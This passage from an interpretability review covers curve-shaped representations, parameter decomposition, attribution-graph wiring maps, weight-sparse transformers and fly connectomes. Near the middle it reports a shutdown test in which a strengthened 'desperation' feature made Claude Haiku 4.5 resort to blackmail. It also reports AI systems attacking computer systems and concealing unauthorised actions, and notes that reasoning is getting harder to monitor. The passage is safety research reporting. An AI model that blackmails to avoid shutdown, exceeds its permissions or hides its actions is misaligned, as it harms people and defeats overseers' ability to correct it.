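Moving forward two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day, and Sunday leads back to Monday without a special rule. Neither coordinate means anything by itself. A map with one node for each coordinate would not show the rotation, and neither would a map with seven unconnected nodes, one for each day.

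In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where lines break in fixed-width text, which requires it to track this count and compare it with the line width. The researchers found that the count lies along a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the residual stream. Attention heads compare the count with the width by turning the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width.

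Representing a count and a width along a straight line would not let an attention head detect when they are equal. The head scores two positions by a product of their vectors. If a single direction represented both numbers, a count of a and a width of b would give a score proportional to a × b, which keeps growing as either number grows and doesn't peak when they are equal. If the numbers were represented as angles α and β on a circle, the score would be cos(α − β), which is highest exactly when the two match.

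A dictionary divides such a curve into overlapping stretches. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature is active at low character counts, another at somewhat higher ones, and so on along the line. Each feature has a sensible label, but the labels don't show that the features belong to one curve.

The pieces a dictionary cuts a curve into also have no natural size. Suppose a quantity runs round a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary has ten evenly spaced feature directions, 36 degrees apart. A point midway between two of them is 18 degrees from each. If only one feature may be active, the smallest possible squared error at that point is sin²(18°), or 9.5%. Twenty features reduce this to 2.4% and forty to 0.6%. A larger dictionary can always lower its loss by cutting the curve more finely, so some feature splitting may come from curves rather than from ever narrower concepts.

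Curves also affect steering. On the idealised circle, pushing the activations in a straight line from Monday to Thursday takes them within 0.22 of the centre, where no day lies and the model may behave oddly. Following the circle takes them through Tuesday and Wednesday. In May 2026 Goodfire published several studies of such shapes, including one on steering along them and one on whether SAEs can capture them. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* introduces the idea with a model trained on images of "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The car's state is described by its position and velocity, so it is natural to look inside the model for a surface with two coordinates instead of a list of separate features.

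Someone who favours directions can reply that a circle lies in a plane, and two directions span a plane. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post that reproduces one of Goodfire's experiments, accordingly treats this "geometric turn" as a generalisation of the linear representation hypothesis. Dictionary features that each cover a stretch of a curve can also be good nodes. Replacing features with curves is difficult because most concepts have no obvious order. "Texas", for example, is not a value on a scale. Researchers also tend to find curves where they already expect a number or a cycle, and they have no equivalent of a dictionary that lists all the curves in a model.

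### Taking the weights apart

Neurons, dictionary features and curves all describe activations, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the weights. The aim is to write the model's parameters as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any given input.

In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix W becomes a sum of pieces made from two vectors:

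W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vector v sets what a piece reads and u sets what it writes. Suppose one piece reads the first number of its input and writes that number times (0, 2), while another reads the second number and writes that number times (1, 0). On the input (3, 0), the first piece produces (0, 6) and the second produces nothing, so we can delete the second without changing the result. On (0, 3), we can delete the first instead. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

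Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so training has to select among them. It looks for pieces that sum to the original weights, are simple, and are needed as rarely as possible. An extra term holds whatever the pieces leave out, so that the sum is exact. A helper network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then scales the less important pieces down and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with importance g may keep any share of its strength between g and 1:

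share kept = g + (1 − g) × r

where r lies between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the piece keeps 60% of its strength. In Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, r was random. The 2026 method chooses the values that do the most damage, so a piece counts as unnecessary only if the output survives the worst combination of removals that training can find.

This is a much harder test than removing everything outside a circuit at once, and it discourages feature splitting. Suppose a decomposition splits a model's single mechanism for dogs into a piece for poodles and a piece for terriers. Both pieces read much the same direction, so the terrier piece also responds to text about a poodle. Removing it changes the output, so the helper network has to mark it as necessary. Splitting the mechanism therefore makes more pieces necessary on each input, whereas splitting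 a feature in an SAE can make fewer features active.

The method also works on attention, which transcoders don't cover. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that extend over several heads and have recognisable roles. For example, one piece on the query side responds to some forms of "to be" and combines with a piece on the key side to detect "it" followed by such a verb. As a demonstration, the researchers edited some of the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, with the intended result. A dictionary can't support that kind of edit directly, because its features are not made of the model's parameters.

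The main limitation is the size of the models these methods can handle. An earlier method from the same group needed too much computation for anything but toy models. The 2025 version worked on slightly larger ones, and other work applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. The 2026 version decomposes a complete language model, but that model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. On that model, Bushnaq and colleagues report a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieved, with less splitting and labels that were about as good. They also note that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that a real network has such mechanisms.

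### Experiments that could settle it

These results don't show which candidate is the best unit. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs on only one grammatical contrast. Bushnaq and colleagues compared pieces of the weights with transcoders on a model more than a hundred times smaller. Studies of curves mostly test whether a particular quantity has a particular shape.

A fair comparison would test every kind of unit in the same way, on the same model and behaviours. The worst-case removals used in parameter decomposition, where an adversary chooses which units outside the circuit to remove, would make a good common test. Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons pass when all the other neurons are set to their averages, but we can't assume they would pass this test. A circuit that did would deserve much more trust than its present score justifies.

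The comparison would also have to measure the length of the whole explanation, including edges and exceptions, needed to predict the model's behaviour on new text to a fixed accuracy. Counting nodes is not enough, because a curve can replace dozens of features with one object but still needs a description of its shape, and a neuron with a short label may have 500 connections.

Parameter decomposition could also provide an independent test of the case for neurons. Each neuron has its own input weights and output vector, so a piece of an MLP matrix can coincide with one neuron, but the training doesn't force it to. If most pieces in a large model matched single neurons, that would strongly support Cammarata's view. The stable transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched to single neurons are already tentative evidence for it. If most pieces instead spread over many neurons, as they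 spread over several heads in attention, labels for individual neurons would miss much of how the model works, even if each label looked clean.

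## Can one wiring diagram cover a whole model?

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" in one run. A different prompt needs a new graph, because the edges depend on the activations in that run. A wiring diagram of the whole model would list connections that hold for any text, so a researcher could look up a feature and see what it can affect. Researchers have tried to calculate such a diagram from the weights of a dictionary. They have also trained models with so few connections that the models' own weights might serve as the diagram.

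### The part of a connection that stays the same

On any prompt, a source feature s can influence a target feature t by three routes. Its output can stay in the residual stream at the same token until the target reads it, attention heads can carry it to the target, or it can act through other features in between. Ameisen and colleagues built their general map from the first route, because the prompt affects it only through the source's activity. The strength of this route per unit of activity is the virtual weight:

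V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ dₛ(ℓ)) · eₜ

As in the edge formula, dₛ(ℓ) is what the source writes to layer ℓ and eₜ is the pattern the target responds to. Suppose the source writes (1, 0) to one layer and (0.5, 1) to the next, and the target's pattern is (2, −1). The outputs sum to (1.5, 1), so the virtual weight is 3 − 1 = 2. If the source's activity is 3 on some prompt, the source adds 6 to the target's input.

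An edge in an attribution graph is this contribution plus whatever attention heads carry from the source to the target. The heads' matrices are fixed too, but attention patterns scale their effect differently on every prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues left the heads' contribution out of the general map. Even a perfect table of virtual weights would therefore show only how features at the same position in the text affect one another, and would miss how information about Dallas gets from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence.

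### Connections that never matter

Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, which makes nearly 50 trillion pairs in which one feature could feed another. Almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, because the features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. If a feature for knitting patterns happens to write in a direction that a feature for Korean legal terms reads, the weight between them could be large. But if no text activates both features, the connection never affects what the model does. Researchers call such weights interference.

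Keeping only the largest weights would not remove interference, because there are too many pairs. Suppose ten million features write in random directions to a stream with 4,000 dimensions, and all the vectors have length 1. The typical overlap with a given target's pattern would be about 0.016, but the largest would be about 0.08 by chance. A real connection with an overlap of 0.05 would rank below thousands of accidental ones.

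Ameisen and colleagues saw this problem when they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. A few made sense, including those linking it to a similar feature and to one for ultimate frisbee. Many of the others linked it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

### Weighting by what is active together

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

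TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the two features' activities, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activity, weighting each token by the target's activity. The researchers use this weighting because features often respond to unrelated things when they are weakly active.

Dividing by E[aₜ] keeps rare targets from scoring low merely because they are rare. Suppose a target is on for 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, and the source then has an average activity of 2. With a virtual weight of 0.5, the average contribution over all tokens would be only 0.01, but TWERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The table compares this connection with three others, all with invented numbers:

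| Connection | Virtual weight | Source's weighted average activity | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source helps to activate the target | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| The two are never active together | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source always silences the target | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny weight, very active source | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the correction works as intended and removes a large weight that never matters. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense, and the links to the similar feature and to ultimate frisbee remained.

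The third row shows a serious flaw in TWERA. If a source switches its target off whenever it is active, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero, the same as an accidental one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "known answer" features keep the model from refusing questions about Michael Jordan by suppressing "can't answer" features. The more complete the suppression, the closer the connection's score is to zero. A map made with TWERA would therefore show what triggers a refusal but could omit what suppresses it. Inhibition that only reduces a target's activity does get a negative score.

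The fourth row illustrates another problem that Ameisen and colleagues reported, which is that many connections with extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA scores. The correction therefore changes which connections look important instead of only deleting the bad ones. The scores also depend on the sample of text, so computer code would give a different map from conversations. TWERA thus describes the model together with its usual input, whereas virtual weights alone describe the dictionary's wiring but include the interference.

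### 36 + 59 and the other 9,999 sums

Interference is also less of a problem if researchers map only the features that a narrow task uses. Ameisen and colleagues did this for adding two numbers from 0 to 99. They began with a single sum, "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95".

The graph for this sum contains several parallel paths. Features on the two numbers pick out their last digits, exact values and rough sizes. On one path, features for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 activate a feature for that combination, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. On another, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums near 92. A third path works at a precision between these two. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output. 95 fits both the rough size, which would also allow 91 or 94, and the last digit, which would also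 allow 45 or 85.

The features for combinations of digits act like entries in a lookup table, and the model can't do without some such step. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions, so if u(a) comes from the first number and v(b) from the second, the input is u(a) + v(b) plus a constant. Suppose a feature tried to detect every sum equal to 5 directly. It would have to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But

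[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both inputs on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4. A feature for the digits 6 and 9 avoids this problem. It is active on 36 + 59 and 16 + 29. Swapping the second numbers gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which should also activate it because they have the same last digits. Later features can combine many features like this one into a general feature for sums ending in 5.

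The researchers tested the paths by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the last digit 6, which changed the answer to 98, suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for the numbers' rough sizes suppressed the rough-size path but did not affect the last digit. When they reversed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model's probabilities spread over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if it still represented the approximate size of the answer.

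To extend the account beyond one sum, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums and plotted each feature's activity, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a regular grid. They kept the features that were active on at least ten sums and calculated the virtual weights between them. Their published map of the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, which form about 4 million pairs, few enough that accidental overlaps no longer obscure the real connections.

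Most connections in the resulting map made sense given the plots of the features at either end. Features for the numbers being added feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum, as in the graph for 36 + 59. Many features also promote answers directly, such as the lookup feature for 6 and 9, which raises the scores of numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers, so the model seems to combine many partial rules instead of following one procedure such as carrying digits.

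Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition at about the same time, starting from how models represent numbers. They found directions that track a number's size and its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary because both combine rough size with exact remainders. But they concede that some of their own less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be by-products of this representation rather than separate steps.

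Addition is unusually easy to map because researchers can list every possible input, check every feature against the whole list, and find most of the calculation at a single token, the equals sign. They cannot list every request that a model might refuse, or every sentence that mentions Texas. A collection of maps of single tasks would also leave out the connections between tasks, which a diagram of the whole model should include.

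### Predicting a feature's effect from its neighbours

A general map can be useful even if nobody can read all of it, because researchers can look up the connections of one feature at a time. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic used TWERA to explain why two similar-looking features for green had different effects on the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass. One feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", so suppressing it changed the answer. The other feeds features for writing numerical colour codes, so suppressing it mattered only when the question asked for a code.

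The researchers then tested whether such information helps in general. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where suppressing only one member of each group changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the members from most to least likely to be that feature, and scored each ranking as

normalised rank = (place of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

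A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. The result depended on what Opus could see about each feature:

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its main downstream features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, a score of 0.457 means the right feature ranked 2.4 on average, and 0.381 means it ranked 2.1. The improvement is modest, and ten groups are too few to measure it precisely. Researchers usually label features from the texts that activate them. Judging by the starting score of 0.457, those texts were hardly better than guessing at predicting what a feature does in these deliberately confusing groups.

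Anthropic also applied the method to a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. This is a single example, but it shows how a partial map could help researchers decide which features to monitor.

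### Training a model with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most weights set to exactly zero, rather than analyzing an existing model. They consider the general weights between dictionary features too noisy to give clean circuits without a separate analysis for each prompt. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. All the weights can be nonzero at first, and the number allowed gradually falls. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

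Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, so each of those numbers may have its own meaning. One can't freely rotate the stream, as one can in an ordinary transformer, because that would fill the matrices with nonzero weights, and the training method requires most weights to be zero.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do it when they fixed every other unit at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely.

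The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The copied signal determines which mark the model writes. Unlike an attribution graph, this diagram covers both where the head attends and what it copies, and its connections are the model's own weights.

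Correctly predicting how a model handles new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than the circuit's small size, and a second circuit passed this more demanding test. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. If this account is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

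These are still circuits for chosen tasks. To judge how close they come to a general map, Gao and colleagues counted all the connections that a circuit's main components have with the rest of the model. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so the researchers were optimistic that someone could find it without knowing the task in advance. The components of the bracket circuit have 283, plus 1,217 for parts that the simplified account leaves out, and the researchers thought that tracing it without examples of the task would probably be difficult. Some units in the more complex circuits also contribute to several tasks.

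Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

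The researchers therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the bridged sparse model is again a stand-in that may produce the same outputs by a different method.

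### Does each weight have one job?

For a sparse model's weights to serve as its wiring diagram, each weight should have a role that is describable for all text, not just for one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on the MLP weights of four small models. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote short programs to pick out where the weight matters. They kept the best of about a hundred attempts.

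To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the description applied. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.010, and restoring it in the described places cuts the increase to 0.002. The description then accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight only in the other places should help very little. If that leaves an increase of 0.009, those places account for 10%. A description passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a description that covered everything would account for the whole effect without explaining anything.

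The strictest results count only weights whose descriptions held up reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the fairest to compare, because they have the same architecture and training text. Both come from Drori (2026), who combined a sparse core with an ordinary output layer, an approach that loses less capability than fully sparse training. Part of the gap between the two models may reflect how much each weight matters. In an ordinary model, removing a single weight often has too small an effect to measure reliably, so a description of that weight can hardly pass a test.

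Even in the best case, only about 15% of the nonzero weights had a reliable short description. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, roughly a quarter had one. These descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. So a sparse model's weights are far easier to read than an ordinary model's, but most still lack a simple meaning that holds across all text.

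### Counting patterns instead of features

In 2026, one researcher looked for general patterns in attribution graphs by counting the shapes of their connections, regardless of which features they connected. Biologists use this method, called motif analysis, to find small patterns that recur in gene networks more often than expected by chance. The researcher applied it to 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to refusing harmful requests, and compared each graph with random graphs whose nodes had the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges.

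The most striking pattern was the feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. In the Dallas graph, for example, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through Texas features. These loops were more common than expected by chance in all 99 graphs. The mix of patterns was similar across tasks, although the strength of individual patterns varied.

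The comparison with chance has a problem, however. Information in a transformer's forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graphs can't contain cycles or pairs of nodes that feed each other. The random graphs were supposed to have the same restriction, yet the analysis found fewer of these patterns in the real graphs than in the random ones. This is possible only if the random graphs contained backward edges, which would leave them with fewer feedforward loops and make the real graphs look more unusual than they are. Feedforward loops are also to be expected when every feature can write directly to many later layers. Even a sound count would not show which features connect to which, so it could complement a map of the model but not replace one.

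### Anthropic's change of plan

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of a complete diagram. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey attributes the shift to the needs of current safety work. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

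Recent events explain much of this change. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newer models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in the context influenced it. Researchers can investigate these questions by studying particular transcripts, without a map of everything the model can do.

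## How do neuroscientists make a wiring diagram of a brain, and what has it told them?

Neuroscientists have made complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, of a few small nervous systems, and have had decades to find out how much these diagrams explain. A connectome records an animal's biological neurons and the synapses between them, the junctions where one cell passes signals to another. The first, published in 1986, covers a worm about a millimetre long. The largest by number of neurons, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly.

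### From a piece of tissue to a list of connections

Researchers first preserve the tissue with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals so that the cell membranes show up, and set it in resin. They then need an electron microscope, because the details are far too small for an ordinary light microscope. The finest branches of a fly's cells are less than 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap at a synapse is 10 to 20 nanometres.

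Researchers get images from inside the block in two ways. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, cut 7,010 sections from the nervous system of a female fly, collected them on a tape and imaged each one. For a male fly, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, used microscopes that image the surface of the block, shave off a thin layer with a beam of ions, and repeat the process. Seven machines took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres, producing 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres across.

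A neural network then traces each cell by starting at one pixel and finding all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It sometimes cuts a thin branch off its cell or fuses two neighbours into one. People have to correct these mistakes by hand, which took an estimated 44 person-years for the male fly. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is a little under half an hour for each of the fly's 166,691 neurons. Berg and colleagues checked for missed cells by counting nuclei, and found that 98.9% of the nuclei lay inside a corrected cell.

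Another program looks for synapses. In the male fly, it found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. There are more receiving sites because a sending site in a fly usually faces several receiving cells. About 82% of the detections were correct, and the program found about 81% of the real synapses. These errors matter little where two cells share many synapses. If the program misses one in five, it still finds about 40 synapses in a connection of 50, but it may miss a connection that has only one. A connection detected from a single synapse may also be false. Researchers therefore often ignore connections with fewer synapses than some minimum, as Seung (2024) notes in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*.

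Researchers can map a synapse only if they have identified the cells at both ends. In the male fly, 94% of the sending sites belong to identified cells but only 42% of the receiving sites do, because many receiving sites lie on thin twigs that the tracing never joined to a cell. Both ends belong to identified cells for 40.1% of the connections, or about 125 million. In Bates and colleagues' map of the female fly, the figure is 18%. A "complete" connectome therefore contains nearly every cell but less than half of the synapses. The relative strengths of connections could still be accurate if the losses are spread evenly. Bates and colleagues found some support for this, since the share of synapses between matched pairs of cell types agreed closely with earlier maps.

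Finally, researchers sort the cells into types by their shape and connections. Berg and colleagues defined 11,691 types and matched 97.5% of the cells to a type in at least one earlier map. They revised the types of only about 4% of the cells in a female brain, whereas an earlier round of matching had changed over 44% of the types. The sorting isn't finished. The number of types that look the same in both sexes rose from 7,205 in the preprint to 8,069 in the final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026).

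### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of mouse

In the 1960s the biologist Sydney Brenner chose the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for the first attempt at a complete map of a nervous system. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* explains that the worm's small size gave the project a reasonable chance of success, since all the work had to be done by hand. White and colleagues published the result in 1986. More powerful computers and other advances made new studies of this kind possible only 26 years later, according to Emmons (2015) in *The beginning of connectomics*.

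The 1986 map had a gap in the cord that runs along the worm's belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) criticises earlier attempts to fill the gap, which assumed that a few reconstructed cells were typical of the rest. In 2019 Cook and colleagues published fuller maps of both adult sexes that include muscles and other organs. *Edge-colored directed subgraph enumeration on the connectome* counts 473 nodes and 6,897 connected pairs in the hermaphrodite, and 598 nodes and 7,725 pairs in the male.

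The same paper lists maps of younger worms, which show how much the wiring changes with age. Among 225 cells, the number of connected pairs rises from 775 at hatching to about 2,190 in adults. A connectome records one animal at one moment, and the animal's synapses may have been different a day earlier.

An online community called FlyWire corrected the machine tracing of a female fruit fly's whole brain. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report 139,255 neurons of more than 8,400 types. The brain has about 130 million synapses, of which 54.5 million connect two neurons on the map. Where this map overlaps with an earlier one of half of another fly's brain, the strong connections largely agree, so one fly's wiring is a fair guide to another's. But the main cells of the mushroom body, a structure that flies need for learning about smells,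 vary a good deal between individuals.

The mouse map covers a much smaller fraction of the brain, but it includes recordings of neural activity. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue by electron microscopy. That tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. People have corrected the reconstructions of only some of the cells, and connections to the rest of the brain end at the edge of the block.

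| Map | Size | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 biological neurons | About 5,000, plus 600 direct electrical contacts |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 biological neurons | 54.5 million between mapped cells |
| Part of mouse visual cortex, 2025 | More than 200,000 cells of all kinds | About 500 million detected |
| Female fly brain and nerve cord, June 2026 | 155,916 biological neurons | 18% with both cells identified |
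| Male fly brain and nerve cord, September 2026 | 166,691 biological neurons | About 125 million between mapped cells |

The male fly's higher synapse count in the table may not reflect a difference between the sexes, because the teams used different microscopes and detection programs, and the 2024 map leaves out the nerve cord. No one has yet finished a fully corrected connectome of a whole vertebrate brain. Januszewski and Jain expect the larval zebrafish to be among the first, because its brain is small enough for current methods.

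### What touches, what is active together and what drives what

A connectome shows which cells have synapses with each other and how many, which is called structural connectivity. Two cells have functional connectivity, a statistical relationship, if they tend to be active together. They have effective connectivity, a causal relationship, if changing one cell's activity changes the other's.

Synaptic, functional and effective connectivity can differ even among three cells. Suppose A has synapses onto B and C and activates both whenever it is active, but B and C have no synapses with each other. B and C are functionally connected because their activity rises and falls together, but stimulating B has no effect on C. Effective connectivity can also exist without a direct synapse. If A activates B and B activates a fourth cell, A is effectively connected to that cell. And a synapse can be too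 weak, or too dependent on other inputs, to have any effect by itself.

Researchers have long estimated functional connectivity from recordings, using statistics to help guess which cell affects which. The Simons Foundation (2022) describes a more direct approach, which uses optogenetics. Researchers give cells a light-sensitive protein, switch on one cell with light and watch how the others respond. The foundation calls the result "causal connectivity", but some researchers call causal measurements of this kind functional.

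Measuring every pair in a fly this way is impractical, so researchers also try to estimate effective connectivity from the wiring. Bates and colleagues treat the nervous system as a linear network. If W holds the strengths of the direct connections and s is a steady stimulus, the resulting activity r has to satisfy r = s + Wr, which gives

r = (I − W)⁻¹ s

provided that signals fade as they pass from cell to cell. Like the influence scores for attribution graphs, this adds up the effects along paths of every length.

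With this measure, Bates and colleagues found that the strongest influences on a fly's muscles, glands and internal organs generally come from sensory cells in the same part of the body, forming local loops. Longer connections between the brain and nerve cord coordinate these loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them. The calculation assumes that cells respond in proportion to their input, which real cells often don't, so it ranks likely influences rather than measuring them.

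Modelling the activity in a wiring diagram can lead to different conclusions than tracing its paths. Other analyses of the fly brain found short paths between almost any two cells, which suggests that a signal could easily spread everywhere. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled how activity changes over time and found small, largely independent groups of cells. In the model, stimulating one group had little effect outside it. Both results come from anatomy, and the paper says that only experiments that perturb the brain can show how far signals travel.

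### Predicting activity from wiring

The fly's visual system provides a good test of what can be predicted from wiring, because researchers had already recorded from many of its cells. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of 64 cell types involved in seeing motion. They used the connectome to set which cells were connected and by how many synapses. The connectome does not show how quickly each type of cell responds, how active it is at rest, or how strong a single synapse is, so the model had 734 unknown numbers.

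The researchers set these numbers by training the model to estimate how things move in short film clips. They used no recordings from flies in the training, but the activity of the model's cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, the model correctly separated cells that respond to brightening from cells that respond to darkening, and it identified the two types, T4 and T5, that detect the direction of motion.

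So wiring can contribute a lot to predicting activity, but the researchers also knew that this part of the brain detects motion, and they trained the model to do the same. They would have had less information about a region whose purpose is unknown. They also found that the strategy is more likely to succeed when each cell connects to only a few others, as is usual in brains.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did without training. They simulated the whole fly brain using a very simple model of each cell, in which a voltage v drifts back to its resting value unless input pushes it away:

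τ · dv/dt = −(v − v_rest) + input

When the voltage v reaches a threshold, the cell fires and v resets. Each spike pushes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between the two cells. The direction depends on the chemical that the sending cell probably releases, which a program predicts from the images. Suppose each synapse contributes 0.3 millivolts and a cell fires at 7 millivolts above rest. A spike arriving through 20 excitatory synapses adds 6 millivolts, which isn't enough, but a second one soon afterwards will make the cell fire.

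Shiu and colleagues then activated the model's sugar-sensing cells. Activity spread to cells that, in real flies, respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. The researchers also used the model to predict which cells in the brain's feeding region would activate the motor cells, then tested this by switching on the corresponding cells in living flies with light. The results matched the predictions well. The model also correctly predicted how different tastes interact. When the researchers activated the model's touch-sensitive antennal cells, activity spread to the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

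The model's success is surprising, because it uses the same rule for every cell and leaves out electrical contacts and most chemical signals that travel outside synapses. Feeding and grooming are probably favourable cases, since the paths from sensory cells to muscles are fairly short and a strong stimulus dominates them. The simulated brain is also silent until someone stimulates it, so it is a poor guide to circuits that work by suppressing ongoing activity.

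Some predictions from wiring have not yet been tested. Seung used the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system to predict that these cells help the fly see shapes, and that each type responds to edges or lines at particular angles. Recordings from the cells could test this.

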